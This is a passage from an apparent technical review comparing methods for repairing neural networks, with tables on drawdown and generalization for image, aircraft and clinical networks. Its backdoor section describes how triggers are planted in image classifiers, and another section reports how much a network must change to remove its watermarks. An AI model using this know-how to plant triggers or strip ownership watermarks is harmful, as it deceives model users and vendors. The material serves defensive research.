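Five hundred regions therefore add about 318 million parameters. Classifying a single image with the repaired network took a minute and 8 GB of memory on a graphics processor.

The other methods slow a network down far less than REASSURE, which adds to the classification time with every region it repairs. Before repair, the 3×100 network took 0.2 seconds to classify 10,000 images. It took the same time after repair with APRNN, 0.26 seconds with a lookup table and 0.35 seconds with PRDNN.

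Fu and Li describe two ways to make the patches smaller, one of which is to remove redundant inequalities, since a unit whose boundary lies far from the region doesn't help define it. On the HCAS aircraft network, an average of only 3.28 of 125 inequalities per region remained, and each patch added 66 parameters. The figure of 318 million above matches the formula with every inequality kept, so removing some would reduce it. The size of the reduction is unclear, because regions with 784 dimensions may need far more inequalities than regions with three.

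The other way is to repair in feature space, after an intermediate layer. On an ImageNet network, this added about 500,000 parameters per repair, 0.1% of what a patch starting from the input would have needed.

### Fifteen kinds of corruption

Ma and colleagues tested ProRepair on all 15 kinds of image in MNIST-C, repairing the network separately for each kind. On fog, the network repaired with ProRepair classified 81.9% of held-out digits correctly, compared with 56.2% for APRNN and 30.0% for PRDNN. PRDNN lost about as much accuracy on clean digits as it gained on foggy ones.

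ProRepair gains an average of 12.8 points on the 6×100 network, much less than it gains on fog, because many of the corruptions caused few errors before repair. The next table groups the corruptions by the original network's accuracy on them and gives each group's average generalization in points.

| Accuracy before repair | Kinds of image | ProRepair | APRNN | PRDNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 65% | Fog, brightness, stripe, scale, canny edges | 32.6 | 17.3 | 5.4 |
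| 73% to 88% | Motion blur, rotation, zigzag, impulse noise | 6.6 | −0.7 | 0.1 |
| Above 90% | Shear, glass blur, spatter, dotted line, shot noise, unaltered digits | 0.5 | −1.5 | −0.9 |

Fog and brightness account for more than half of ProRepair's total gain over the 15 kinds of corruption. An average like this depends heavily on how many difficult corruptions a dataset includes. On the six easiest kinds, PRDNN and APRNN both corrected every listed image, but PRDNN lowered accuracy on similar held-out images for all six kinds and APRNN for five.

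The repair sets for the easy kinds of corruption must also differ from the rest. Ma and colleagues picked 100 images for each repair from a pool of 1,000, but a network that gets more than 90% of images right should make fewer than 100 errors on such a pool. Either these repair sets were smaller, or they included images that the network already classified correctly.

The paper's overall averages also include the 9×100 and 9×200 networks, and they look much worse for the older methods:

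| Average over all networks and corruptions | ProRepair | APRNN | PRDNN | REASSURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawdown (points) | 1.8 | 9.0 | 10.4 | 0 |
| Accuracy on held-out corrupted digits after repair | 85% | 71.8% | 67.2% | Almost unchanged |

The second row gives accuracies, not gains, and the paper does not state the three networks' average accuracy before repair, so these figures can't go into the main table.

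If the three networks count equally, the drawdown on the two deeper ones must have averaged about 12 points for APRNN and 14 for PRDNN. Tao and colleagues measured much lower drawdowns for APRNN, 2.7 and 1.4 points, on networks of the same two shapes. They tested only fog, but on the 6×100 network APRNN's drawdown for fog was close to its average over all 15 kinds of corruption. A different choice of layer might explain the gap, although Ma and colleagues write that they tried to select the best-performing layer for each baseline.

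ProRepair was also the fastest method, averaging 1.8 seconds per repair, compared with nine seconds for PRDNN, 269 for APRNN and over 4,000 for REASSURE. But this test, too, had no fine-tuning baseline, which matters more here because ProRepair uses gradient descent to change the early layers. Without a plain gradient-descent run on the same images, we can't tell how much of ProRepair's advantage over the linear programs comes from its target boxes and how much from gradient descent.

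### Weather-corrupted photographs

Tao and colleagues also used APRNN on two large convolutional networks, ResNet152 (60 million parameters) and VGG19 (144 million). PRDNN ran out of memory on both. APRNN's repairs on 50 foggy photographs took between 32 and 45 minutes.

The generalization set has only 200 images, so the gains of 19 and 23 points correspond to 38 and 46 images. The drawdown figures are much more precise because they come from 50,000 clean photographs. On these, VGG19 lost a net 10 correct answers and ResNet152 about 660.

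Nawas and colleagues ran a harder test that used different photographs in the repair and generalization sets. They mainly repaired *vision transformers*, which divide a photograph into patches and process them as a sequence. The repair set has 500 images per class, made from five photographs by adding fog, frost, snow or brightness at five strengths and rotating each result to five angles. The generalization set contains the other 45 photographs of each class, changed in the same ways.

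One repair method uses a linear program that changes only the last-layer weights and biases for the classes in the repair set. When the repair set covers four of the 1,000 classes, the scores for the other 996 do not change. A correctly classified photograph from one of those 996 classes can therefore become misclassified only if the score for a repaired class rises above the score for the correct class. This hardly ever happened on clean photographs with the transformer ViT-L/32, where the drawdown was 0.01 points.

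Fine-tuning the last layer generalized better than the linear program, by about 10 points on ViT-L/32, but its drawdown grew with the size of the repair. With 20 classes and 10,000 images, fine-tuning lost 3.2 points and gained 36.2, while the linear program lost 0.02 and gained 31.7. One round of fine-tuning followed by the linear program lost 0.7 and gained 37.8. Results were similar on a second transformer, DeiT.

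The linear program does not guarantee low drawdown, however. In further tests on transformers reduced to 50 classes, Nawas and colleagues compared their restricted program with a standard version that can change the weights for every class. The standard version's drawdown was at most 0.4 points in nine of ten repairs but 8.0 points in the other, where the restricted program's drawdown was only 0.9.

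Fine-tuning all the layers cut both transformers' accuracy on clean photographs to about 0.2%, from 77.0% for ViT-L/32 and 81.7% for DeiT. Fine-tuning only the last layer left ResNet152 with 0.39% accuracy, or about 196 correct answers out of 50,000. The drawdown set has 200 photographs from the four repaired classes, so ResNet152 was probably assigning nearly every photograph to one of those classes.

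That ruined network also has the highest generalization score in the experiment, 56.6 points. As with the rotated eights, the generalization set contains only the repaired classes, so a bias towards them raises the score. Here the bias can be seen in the network's drawdown.

A milder bias could still go unnoticed because neither test set contains foggy photographs from the other 996 classes. Those images are the most likely to resemble the repaired ones and get a repaired label by mistake. In the street-sign example that Nawas and colleagues use to motivate the method, the repaired network might start labeling other foggy scenes as street signs.

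Results with more classes are more informative, because favoring a few labels helps less. With five foggy photographs from each of 400 classes, the linear program gained 5.4 points on ViT-L/32 at a drawdown of 0.1, and last-layer fine-tuning gained 11.5 points at a drawdown of 5.7. These gains are much smaller than those with four classes. Bias toward a few labels could explain the difference, but having far fewer images per class in the repair sets could also explain it.

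*A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) fine-tuned a related model, ViT-B/16, on 10,000 blurred or noisy validation photographs, using a low learning rate and early stopping. Accuracy improved on new blurred or noisy images and hardly changed on clean ones. This model may have kept its accuracy when the fully fine-tuned ones did not because its training could stop before it classified every image correctly, or because its photographs presumably came from many more than four classes.

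### Effects on other corruptions

A repair for fog might make a network worse at handling noise or blur. The four papers in the main table do not show whether this happens, because they test each repair only on clean images and on the kinds of corruption it was meant to fix.

*AR2* (2025) tests a retraining method for convolutional networks that produces a separate repaired network for each kind of corruption. ImageNet-C has 15 kinds, which gives 210 ways to repair a network for one kind and test it on another. Robustness stayed the same or improved in 138 of them, so it fell in the other 72, about a third. A drawdown set of only clean photographs would have missed these losses.

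On clean ImageNet photographs, the worst of these repaired networks had an error rate of 24.5%, compared with 22.4% for AugMix, a training method that mixes altered copies of each image. But the average error on corrupted images, measured relative to a reference network, was 10.1 points lower.

Plain fine-tuning did worse than *AR2* in the same paper's tests on corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, with a relative error of 82.0% compared with 30.4%. On one type of noise, its relative error reached 166%, well above the reference network's own error.

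## Tests on unrelated errors, watermarks and backdoors

When faulty inputs share no visible feature, there is little reason to expect that correcting some will improve the others, so experiments on such inputs mainly measured the damage done by the repair. With a backdoor, by contrast, one trigger that an attacker planted in the training data causes every error, so a repair has a good chance of also correcting errors that weren't used to make it.

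### Natural Adversarial Examples on SqueezeNet

Sotoudeh and Thakur reduced SqueezeNet to nine of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. It then classified 93.6% of about 500 ordinary photographs correctly, but only 18.6% of the 752 Natural Adversarial Examples from the same classes. They repaired it on 100, 200, 400 and all 752 of these examples, trying each of ten layers in turn. The repair sets included images the network already classified correctly, about 140 in the largest set.

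The table gives drawdown in percentage points. The fine-tuning columns cover two batch sizes, and the last column gives the share of the repair set that early-stopped fine-tuning got right.

| Images | PRDNN, best layer | PRDNN, worst layer | Fine-tuning | Early-stopped fine-tuning | Its efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6 | 39.0 | 8.2 and 10.2 | 0 and −0.7 | 24% to 28% |
| 200 | 1.1 | 40.8 | 9.6 | −0.4 | 20% to 22% |
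| 400 | 5.1 | 51.4 | 11.1 and 13.8 | −0.4 | 21% |
| 752 | 5.3 | 58.8 | 13.4 and 15.4 | −0.4 | 18% to 19% |

With all 752 images, repairing the best layer with PRDNN lowered accuracy by 5.3 points (about 25 photographs), less than half the loss from fine-tuning. That repair took eight and a half minutes, while fine-tuning took between 82 minutes and two and a half hours. But a user has to repair every layer to find the best one, which took more than four hours one layer at a time.

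Early-stopped fine-tuning did no damage, but it repaired hardly anything. In one of the two runs on 752 images, the final network got 18.2% right, slightly less than before. Reporting the layer with the lowest drawdown makes this outcome more likely, because it favors layers that the training barely changed.

Sotoudeh and Thakur attribute PRDNN's low drawdown to its guarantee of a minimal change. The results for the worst layer contradict this, because those repairs were also the smallest possible for their layer, yet they caused about four times as much drawdown as fine-tuning. Repairing later layers generally caused less drawdown than repairing earlier ones, so they suggest choosing later layers. With 752 images, two of the ten layers had no valid repair, and the solver ran out of time on another.

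### Misclassified digits

In Fu and Li's repairs of misclassified MNIST test images, the drawdown on the rest of the test set, calculated from their published accuracies, was as follows, in points:

| Images repaired | REASSURE | Retraining | PRDNN | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0 | −0.2 | 1.1 | 19.6 |
| 50 | 0 | −0.2 | 1.8 | 31.7 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 2.9 | 17.3 |

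Retraining, which used the original training data as well as the faulty digits, did at least as well as REASSURE. In the repairs of 20 and 50 digits, it also got about 20 more of the other test digits right, so it must have corrected at least that many errors that were not on the list. The extra training might have done this even without the faulty digits. Retraining changed the network's outputs more than REASSURE did. With 100 digits repaired, the average change was 0.0084 for retraining and 0.0011 for REASSURE.

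Fu and Li's fine-tuning on the faulty digits alone was erratic, and did more damage with 50 digits than with 100. With the same learning rate (0.01) and momentum (0.9), Sotoudeh and Thakur's fine-tuning on foggy digits never lost more than 8.3 points. Their training data came from lines that started at clean digits, so the training error would have risen if the network had forgotten how to classify clean digits. Training only on errors doesn't penalize this forgetting.

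### AlexNet, ResNet152 and VGG19

Fu and Li also repaired AlexNet, an older ImageNet classifier, on Natural Adversarial Examples. They reduced it to ten classes and replaced its last layers with a small network of their own. Its accuracy before repair was 83.1%. The drawdown in points was:

| Images repaired | REASSURE | Retraining | PRDNN | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 5.2 |
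| 20 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 14.6 |
| 50 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 14.2 | 16.2 |

Repairing the network with PRDNN on 50 photographs lowered its accuracy to 68.9%. Retraining did less damage than REASSURE in two of the three repairs. In the repair with 50 photographs, however, retraining had corrected only 48 when Fu and Li stopped it after 100 passes through the data.

REASSURE repaired this network in feature space, where it does not guarantee locality for input images, so some drawdown is unsurprising. But such a large loss is hard to reconcile with the small change in the outputs. With 20 photographs repaired, the outputs changed by 0.0012 on average, yet at least 1.8% of the test photographs must have gone from correctly classified to misclassified. Even if those photographs account for the entire change, their outputs moved by only 0.067 on average, so the correct class can have led by no more than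 about 0.13 on average before the repair. This is possible, but part of the loss could also come from a difference between two sets of images, because Fu and Li describe the 83.1% as test accuracy and the later figures as validation accuracy.

Tao and colleagues repaired ResNet152 and VGG19, which are deeper than AlexNet, and kept all 1,000 classes. They repaired each network on the first 50 Natural Adversarial Examples that it misclassified. PRDNN ran out of memory on both networks. APRNN took 49 minutes on ResNet152, with a drawdown of 1.33 points, and 61 minutes on VGG19, with a drawdown of 0.72 points.

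We can roughly compare these results with repairs of the same networks on 50 foggy photographs, where the errors share a cause. ResNet152 had a net loss of about 660 correct classifications on the 50,000 clean photographs in both cases. VGG19 lost about 360 after repair of the unrelated errors and only 10 after repair on the foggy photographs. Two networks are too few to tell whether unrelated errors are generally more harmful to repair. The experiment also had no fine-tuning baseline.

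### Why PRDNN looks good in one paper and poor in another

PRDNN seems fairly safe on SqueezeNet, but on AlexNet, with 50 photographs, it did almost as much damage as fine-tuning. It still did better than fine-tuning on Natural Adversarial Examples in both papers, if we use Sotoudeh and Thakur's figures for the best layer. PRDNN looks worse in Fu and Li's paper partly because they also compared it with REASSURE, which changes the network's behavior very little outside the faulty inputs.

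The choice of layer could explain most of the remaining difference. Sotoudeh and Thakur report the best of ten layers, while Fu and Li report only the last layer of AlexNet. Fu and Li's choice follows Sotoudeh and Thakur's advice to repair later layers, so it was not unfair. But the drawdown of 14.2 points is well within the range that Sotoudeh and Thakur found across layers of SqueezeNet, and another layer of AlexNet might have done better.

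The repair sets also differed. PRDNN's linear program for SqueezeNet had to preserve the classifications that were already correct in its repair set, which may have protected similar photographs, whereas Fu and Li's sets contained only errors. AlexNet was also less accurate before repair, so it probably classified more photographs correctly by only a small margin, and a small shift in the outputs would then cause more misclassifications. Neither paper varied these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

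### Watermarks and minimal modification

Most of the evidence on minimal modification comes from an experiment designed to measure how much someone must change a network to remove its watermarks. A vendor can *watermark* a network by training it to give unexpected labels to a set of secret images. If a suspected copy gives the same labels, this is evidence that it came from the vendor's network. Goldberger and colleagues trained a digit classifier with 150 hidden units and 100 watermark images, then searched for the smallest change to the output layer that would give one or more of these images a different label.

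When they minimized the largest change to any weight (the ℓ∞ norm), removing a single watermark lowered accuracy from 97% to between 86% and 88%, depending on the watermark. When they minimized the sum of the absolute changes (the ℓ₁ norm), accuracy averaged 94% but fell to 56% in the worst case.

A short calculation helps to explain this pattern. Let h₁ to h₁₅₀ be the outputs of the hidden units for a watermark image, none of them negative, and let g be the gap between its highest and second-highest scores. The smallest changes that close the gap are

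ℓ∞: g / (2 × sum of all hᵢ)

ℓ₁: g / (largest hᵢ)

The ℓ∞ repair lowers all the weights from active units to the top label and raises those to the second label by the same amount. This shifts both labels' scores for almost every image. The ℓ₁ repair changes a single weight by a large amount, so it affects only the images that activate that unit. The damage ranges from small to severe, depending on how many digits use the unit.

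Fu and Li later used this experiment to compare REASSURE with minimal modification. They could not run Goldberger and colleagues' code, so they tested the repaired networks that came with it. The table compares accuracies in percent. Goldberger and colleagues' figures are averages over many choices of watermarks, except in the last row, which covers all 100.

| Watermarks removed | Goldberger and colleagues, ℓ∞ | Goldberger and colleagues, ℓ₁ | Minimal modification, as measured by Fu and Li | REASSURE |
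|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97 | 97 | 96.8 | 96.8 |
| 1 | 87 | 94 | 87.5 | 96.8 |
| 5 | 59 | 86 | 57.1 | 96.8 |
| 25 | 9.5 | not tried | 6.7 | 96.8 |
| 50 | 4.9 | not tried | 4.8 | 96.8 |
| 100 | 5.1 | not tried | 5.1 | 96.8 |

Fu and Li's measurements agree closely with the original ℓ∞ results, so using the published networks does not seem to have distorted the comparison. But the comparison leaves out the ℓ₁ repairs, which did much less damage on average. Goldberger and colleagues stopped at five watermarks with the ℓ₁ norm because the computation became too slow.

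REASSURE lost no accuracy, even though it had to give each watermark one particular new label, while minimal modification could choose any label other than the original. However, a lookup table would have achieved the same result, and the experiment did not test whether REASSURE affected any watermarks other than the listed ones.

Watermarks are also an unusual fault because the vendor deliberately trained the network to give those labels. The vendor wants removing them to damage the network heavily, and Goldberger and colleagues conclude that 100 watermarks are enough to protect this network because removing them all makes it useless. The final accuracy of 5.1% is below the 10% expected from random guessing. This is probably because the output layer uses some of the same features for a watermark labeled 3 as for a real 3, so changes that suppress the watermark's label also suppress the correct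 label for real digits.

One of the ℓ₁ repairs by Goldberger and colleagues targeted five watermarks but removed 80 of the 100 without a significant loss of accuracy. The network must have used some of the same weights for many of the watermarks. This was a single case, and a watermark counted as removed if its label changed, which is easier to achieve than a correct label.

Their one attempt to repair an actual fault was inconclusive. They tried to make an aircraft network obey a safety rule by repeatedly repairing it on counterexamples. The first two rounds each changed one weight and the third changed two, all by tiny amounts. They stopped the run after several days, while the verifier was still checking the third network. They did not report drawdown for these repairs.

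Refaeli and Katz tried to reduce the damage by finding smaller changes spread over several layers. Their tool, 3M-DNN, splits the network into parts and tries different values for the layers where the parts meet. For each set of values, it finds the smallest one-layer change to each part that would produce them, and it keeps the best combination found before time runs out. They report that it compares favorably with single-layer modification in both accuracy and size of change.

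However, their worked example does not show that a smaller change does less damage. The example is a small network with one input, and they want to change its label at x = 1. This takes a change of ℓ₁ size 2.21 in one layer, or 2.11 spread over two layers, and they prefer the second because they expect it to affect the network's behavior less. But the network has no biases, so scaling a positive input scales every output by the same factor, and all positive inputs get the same label. Any repair at x = 1 that keeps this structure therefore changes the label of every positive input, however small the weight change is.

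### Backdoors

To plant a backdoor, an attacker adds a trigger to some of the training images, usually with a false label. The trained network works normally on clean images but gives the attacker's label to any image with the trigger. Ma and colleagues tested repairs of such networks with three triggers: a small white square in one corner (BadNets), a random pattern blended into the whole image (Blend), and a watermark-like pattern (TrojanNN). They combined the triggers with two kinds of network (ResNet18 and VGG) and four datasets of house numbers (SVHN), traffic signs (GTSRB), and everyday objects in 10 or 100 classes (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100).

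Each repair used 50 triggered images and had to restore their true labels. ProRepair, PRDNN and APRNN received only these images, while SEAM and I-REPAIR also received 1% of the clean training data. SEAM makes the network forget what it learned and then retrains it on clean images. I-REPAIR locates the weights responsible for the errors and fine-tunes them.

The table gives averages in percentage points over the twelve combinations for each kind of network. It leaves out three PRDNN runs that ran out of memory and two APRNN runs that had no solution.

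| Method | ResNet18 drawdown | ResNet18 generalization | VGG drawdown | VGG generalization | Share of the 50 images corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRepair | 2.1 | 68.5 | 1.6 | 65.2 | 100% |
| PRDNN | 14.3 | 9.7 | 63.2 | 13.2 | 100% |
| APRNN | 12.2 | 6.9 | 62.8 | 14.4 | 100% |
| SEAM | 38.3 | 28.7 | 27.2 | 29.8 | 76% |
| I-REPAIR | 6.1 | 15.6 | 7.9 | 11.6 | 35% |

ProRepair did far better than the other methods on both measures, and each repair took about two seconds or less. A bias toward one label cannot explain its high generalization here, because the triggered test images come from all the classes and each counts as correct only if the network gives it its true label.

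PRDNN did especially badly on the house-number ResNet18 with the blended trigger. It corrected the 50 listed images, but accuracy on new triggered images rose only from 6.4% to 6.8%, and accuracy on clean images fell from 95.8% to 83.0%.

Rivals kept more accuracy than ProRepair in four of the 24 combinations:

| Network and trigger | ProRepair: accuracy on clean / new triggered images | Rivals with higher clean accuracy |
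|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, house numbers, Blend | 94.1% / 78.6% | I-REPAIR: 94.5% / 6.4% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10, BadNets | 90.5% / 89.8% | APRNN: 92.9% / 30.2%; PRDNN: 92.4% / 36.6% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10, TrojanNN | 92.1% / 62.4% | APRNN: 92.8% / 15.0%; I-REPAIR: 92.5% / 10.0% |
| VGG, traffic signs, TrojanNN | 96.1% / 73.8% | I-REPAIR: 96.3% / 42.7% |

I-REPAIR corrected none of the 50 listed images in the first and third of these rows, so its high accuracy there has little value. APRNN and PRDNN corrected all 50 in their rows but left most of the backdoor in place.

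Competing methods also lost less accuracy than ProRepair when repairing a backdoor that shifts every class label to the next one. On ResNet18, PRDNN and APRNN each lost about 0.1 points, while ProRepair lost 1.5. However, ProRepair correctly classified 86.7% of new triggered images, compared with 25.2% for PRDNN and 15.6% for APRNN.

I-REPAIR had its best result on a traffic-sign network with tanh units instead of ReLUs. It corrected all 50 images without losing any accuracy, while ProRepair lost 1.4 points. ProRepair again generalized better, with 95.6% of new triggered images correct, compared with 66.4% for I-REPAIR. The paper lists exactly the same SEAM and I-REPAIR accuracies for a network with leaky ReLUs as for the ordinary ReLU network, which is probably a copying error.

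APRNN's damage to the VGG networks is surprising, given its drawdown of only 0.72 points on VGG19 with 50 Natural Adversarial Examples. The trigger may be responsible. If it dominates the features that reach the later layers, 50 images with different true labels may have almost identical features there. Separating them would then require very large weight changes, which would disrupt clean images too. ProRepair would avoid this problem because it changes the early layers, before the features become so similar. This conjecture would also help explain why some of APRNN's linear programs had no solution.

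### Do fixed activation patterns limit generalization?

Ma and colleagues suggest instead that PRDNN and APRNN generalize poorly because both methods fix which units are on for the listed inputs. Earlier studies of backdoors found that triggers often activate certain units unusually strongly. If a repair cannot switch these units off, it has to change the weights to compensate for them. A correction that works for the 50 listed images may then fail on other images, where the same units combine with different ones.

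The paper presents this only as a possibility and does not test it. None of its experiments fixes the activation patterns while keeping the rest of the method the same. ProRepair also differs from the two linear-programming methods in changing early layers, using gradient descent, and aiming for the middle of a safe box instead of the smallest change that works.

The backdoor results give some reason to doubt this explanation. PRDNN fixes the patterns for every input, whereas APRNN fixes them only for the listed ones, so APRNN should generalize better if the explanation is right. But on the 19 combinations that both methods completed, PRDNN gained 11.1 points on average and APRNN gained 11.7. I-REPAIR doesn't fix the patterns at all and gained only slightly more, although it also left most of the listed images uncorrected.

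An experimenter could use PRDNN's two-copy network to test directly whether fixed activation patterns are the main obstacle to generalization. They would train the early layers of the value copy by gradient descent while keeping the activation copy fixed, then repeat the training on an ordinary network with the same images and settings. If the fixed patterns are the main obstacle, the ordinary network should generalize much better.

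## Tests against explicit rules: aircraft, clinical and fairness networks

An experimenter can check a written rule on hundreds of millions of points or on whole linear regions, but the rule determines how much damage the check can reveal. The safety properties for aircraft networks apply only in certain situations and often allow several answers. The protocol in the clinical study specifies the right answer for every request, while a fairness rule requires only that similar people get the same answer.

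### One safety property on ten slices

Sotoudeh and Thakur used PRDNN to repair the aircraft network N₂,₉ so that it obeys the safety property φ₈ everywhere on ten two-dimensional slices of its input space. Only the last layer had a valid repair. They tested the repaired network on 5,466 other points that violated φ₈ before the repair and 5,466 that obeyed it. For comparison, they fine-tuned the network on more than 150,000 random points from the slices, the same as the number of key points in the PRDNN repair.

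| | Points broken, of 5,466 | Points corrected, of 5,466 | Sampled repair points wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRDNN | 0 | 5,176 (94.69%) | 0 |
| Fine-tuning | 650 (11.9%) | 5,250 (96.0%) | 181 |
| Early-stopped fine-tuning, last two layers | Under 1% | 5,466 (100%) | 10 to 50 |
| Early-stopped fine-tuning, earlier layers | Under 1% | Under 10% | 10 to 50 |

(The paper prints 95.8% for the generalization of fine-tuning, but its count of 216 uncorrected points gives 96.0%.)

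Before the repair, the network got only three of the sampled repair points wrong, so both kinds of fine-tuning left more violations on the slices than there were at the start. Ordinary fine-tuning had not finished after 1,000 passes and 78 minutes, while PRDNN took 21 seconds.

Those three errors also help explain why PRDNN did so little damage. Judging by the random sample, the network already satisfied φ₈ almost everywhere on the slices, so most of the linear program's constraints required it to keep a correct answer. These constraints may have limited the damage more than the small size of the weight change did.

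Sotoudeh and Thakur collected their test points from linear regions on slices rather than at random, so the drawdown figures do not measure a share of flight situations. At three errors in 150,000, random sampling would need about 270 million points to find 5,466 violations. Points collected from linear regions may be concentrated where the network bends most. They presumably also lie where φ₈ applies, in which case the zero for PRDNN gives no information about other situations.

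### Counting the points behind the percentages

Tao and colleagues repaired the same network on 24 five-dimensional boxes. Throughout each box, the network had to obey five safety properties and give a single advisory. PRDNN cannot repair such boxes, so the researchers gave it 1,368 points from the boxes instead, about 57 per box. The network PRDNN returned still violated the specification elsewhere in the boxes.

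The published percentages favor APRNN. It corrected 100% of the violations in the generalization set at a property drawdown of 0.60%, while PRDNN corrected 92.58% at 0.45%. But the drawdown set has 283,772,487 points and the generalization set only 169,625, so the counts look quite different:

| | APRNN | PRDNN |
|---|---|---|
| Violations corrected | 169,625 | About 157,000 |
| Points broken | About 1.70 million | About 1.28 million |
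| Points broken for each one corrected | 10.0 | 8.1 |

Compared with PRDNN, APRNN corrected about 12,600 more points and broke about 426,000 more.

These counts show that both repairs made the network break the rules more often only if the two sets have the same sampling density. Tao and colleagues do not give either density. They may have run the original network on one grid and sorted the points by whether it obeyed the rules, which would make the densities equal. In that case, violations rose from 0.06% of the points to 0.60% with APRNN and 0.45% with PRDNN. If they sampled the violations more sparsely than the other points, the original network broke the rules more than 0.06% of the time, and the repairs may have reduced violations.

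Suppose the original network violates the rules in a share v of all situations outside the repaired boxes. Then

change in violations = drawdown × (1 − v) − generalization × v

and the repair reduces violations only if

v > drawdown / (drawdown + generalization)

This threshold is about 0.60% for APRNN and about 0.48% for PRDNN. APRNN leaves fewer violations than PRDNN only if v is above about 2%.

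Sotoudeh and Thakur's three errors in 150,000 points suggest that violations of φ₈ are far rarer than that. But N₂,₉ also violates at least one of the other four properties, and none of the papers reports how often. Anyone with the network could estimate v by running the network on uniformly random inputs.

The same calculation applies to any repair of a rare fault. If a network is wrong in one case in 10,000, a repair that corrects every error but breaks 0.1% of the other cases makes it wrong about ten times as often.

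### Checking whole regions on HCAS

In the HCAS experiment, Fu and Li repaired up to 87 regions where the network should output "strong right" and checked 79 mirror-image regions where it should output "strong left". For each repair, the table gives the number of those 79 regions that it broke, calculated from the published percentages, and then the accuracy on the training data. That accuracy was 97.9% before repair.

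| Regions repaired | REASSURE | PRDNN, first hidden layer | PRDNN, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0; 98.1% | 3; 89.6% | 13; 71.4% |
| 20 | 0; 98.1% | 6; 83.1% | 52; 70.5% |
| 50 | 0; 98.1% | 6; 83.8% | 52; 70.5% |
| 87 | 0; 97.8% | 0; 85.6% | 52; 70.5% |

REASSURE's theorem predicts its zeros. The area it repaired does not touch the area of the mirror-image rule, so a large enough slope parameter guarantees that repair leaves the outputs in the mirror-image area unchanged. The accuracies show that the network also kept nearly all its correct advice elsewhere, which the theorem does not cover.

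PRDNN broke as many as 8% of the regions when it changed the first hidden layer and as many as 66% when it changed the last. The last-layer results for 20, 50 and 87 regions are the same on every measure of damage, so the linear program probably returned the same network each time. The repair may have raised the score for "strong right" across much of the input space, which would explain why the network became wrong on so many regions that need "strong left".

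A last-layer repair of N₂,₉ broke none of the tested points, so the choice of layer alone doesn't explain this damage. As in the tests on photographs, the repair sets may explain part of the difference. Fu and Li's repair sets contained only faulty regions, so PRDNN's linear program didn't require the network to keep any correct advice.

### Repairing a property everywhere it applies

APRNN's repair of N₂,₉ on 27,600 simplices covers every input to which the five properties apply. Property drawdown must therefore be zero and property generalization 100%, so neither measure can reveal damage. Tao and colleagues report no other measure of damage for this repair.

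ProRepair's test on aircraft networks covers more networks but only one rule, property 2. Property 2 applies when the intruder is far away and much slower than the aircraft, and it requires that "clear of conflict" not be the worst-scoring advisory. Ma and colleagues tried to repair 36 networks that violate this rule. ProRepair repaired all 36, taking 0.9 to 21 seconds each, while APRNN repaired eight.

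APRNN's failures include N₂,₉, although Tao and colleagues had repaired that network for property 2 and four other properties at once. The results may differ because the experimenters divided the input space more or less finely. Ma and colleagues write that APRNN needed more than 500 subspaces, prepared by hand, whereas the earlier repair used 27,600. The result of eight out of 36 therefore probably depends on the division as well as the method. ProRepair does have the advantage of dividing the space automatically, into 424 subspaces for N₂,₉ and between 22 and 445 for the other networks.

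### Behavior outside the properties

The training and test data for ACAS Xu are not public, which Ma and colleagues give as their reason for reporting the number of pieces for these repairs instead of accuracy. Their results therefore show that 36 networks now obey property 2, but not how many other advisories changed.

Checking the properties would not detect much of this damage. φ₈ permits either "clear of conflict" or "weak left", and the other four only restrict how "clear of conflict" scores. A network could satisfy all five by always ranking "weak left" first and "clear of conflict" second, whatever its inputs.

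PRDNN's first-layer repair of all 87 regions damaged the HCAS network, but the repaired network obeyed both rules wherever Fu and Li checked them. Only its accuracy on the training data revealed the damage. On ACAS Xu, the same kind of damage could remain hidden.

Some checks need no training data. An experimenter could give the original and repaired networks the same random inputs and count how often their advisories differ. A difference of 0.1% would be much more reassuring than one of 10%, though the count would not show which advisory was right. After a repair for property 2, the experimenter could also check the other properties that apply to the network. The papers on PRDNN, APRNN and ProRepair do not report how often the advisories changed.

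### A protocol that decides every case

The clinical networks avoid this problem because their protocol specifies the right answer for every request. *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* tests networks that screen requests for radiotherapy plans for head and neck cancer. Each request has eight numbers, such as dose limits and volumes. The network must escalate the request to a physicist if any of four rules applies, for example if the dose limit for the spinal cord is lower than the patient's anatomy allows. Otherwise the request goes to automated planning.

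The researchers used the training data to plant one flaw in each of 18 networks. In 12 of them, one rule applied in training only when a second rule also did, so the network could learn to ignore the first. Three learned a cord threshold that was off by 3 Gy (gray, the unit of radiation dose), and three learned a hidden trigger. Claude Opus 5.5, a language model, then received the protocol and the weights but no example requests, and had to find the flaw and edit the weights.

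It identified and removed 16 of the 18 flaws. The comparison methods were given more information. A short script was given the broken rule and wrote a detector for it into the network, and fine-tuning used 200,000 requests labeled by the protocol. Each was tried on all 18 networks. The last column gives the number of correct decisions that became wrong among 416,809 test requests.

| Method | Flaws removed | Parameters changed, of 433 | Correct decisions broken |
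|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, 16 identified flaws | 16 of 16 | 1 to 53, median 3 | 0 in 14 repairs; 2 and 18 in the others |
| Script | 18 of 18 | Those of a few units | 0 in 12 repairs; up to 5,074 in the others |
| Fine-tuning, constant learning rate | 18 of 18 | 378 to 431 | 0 to 2,538, median 32 |
| Fine-tuning, original training schedule | 18 of 18 | 432 or 433 | 0 to 114, median 3 |

Fine-tuning with the original schedule did very little damage although it changed nearly every parameter. Its training requests covered the whole range of inputs, so forgetting a rule would have raised the training error. The script changed only a few units but broke thousands of decisions in the worst case.

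In the search of about 20 million further requests per repair, 12 of the language model's 16 repairs broke no decisions and two broke one each. Of the remaining two, one unnecessarily escalated 3 requests per million and the other 38. If a repair breaks no decisions among 416,809 independent requests, its true rate is at most about seven per million with 95% confidence. If it breaks none among 20 million, that limit falls to about 0.15 per million. The researchers note that a complete verifier could probably replace this sampling with a proof for networks this small, but they did not run one.

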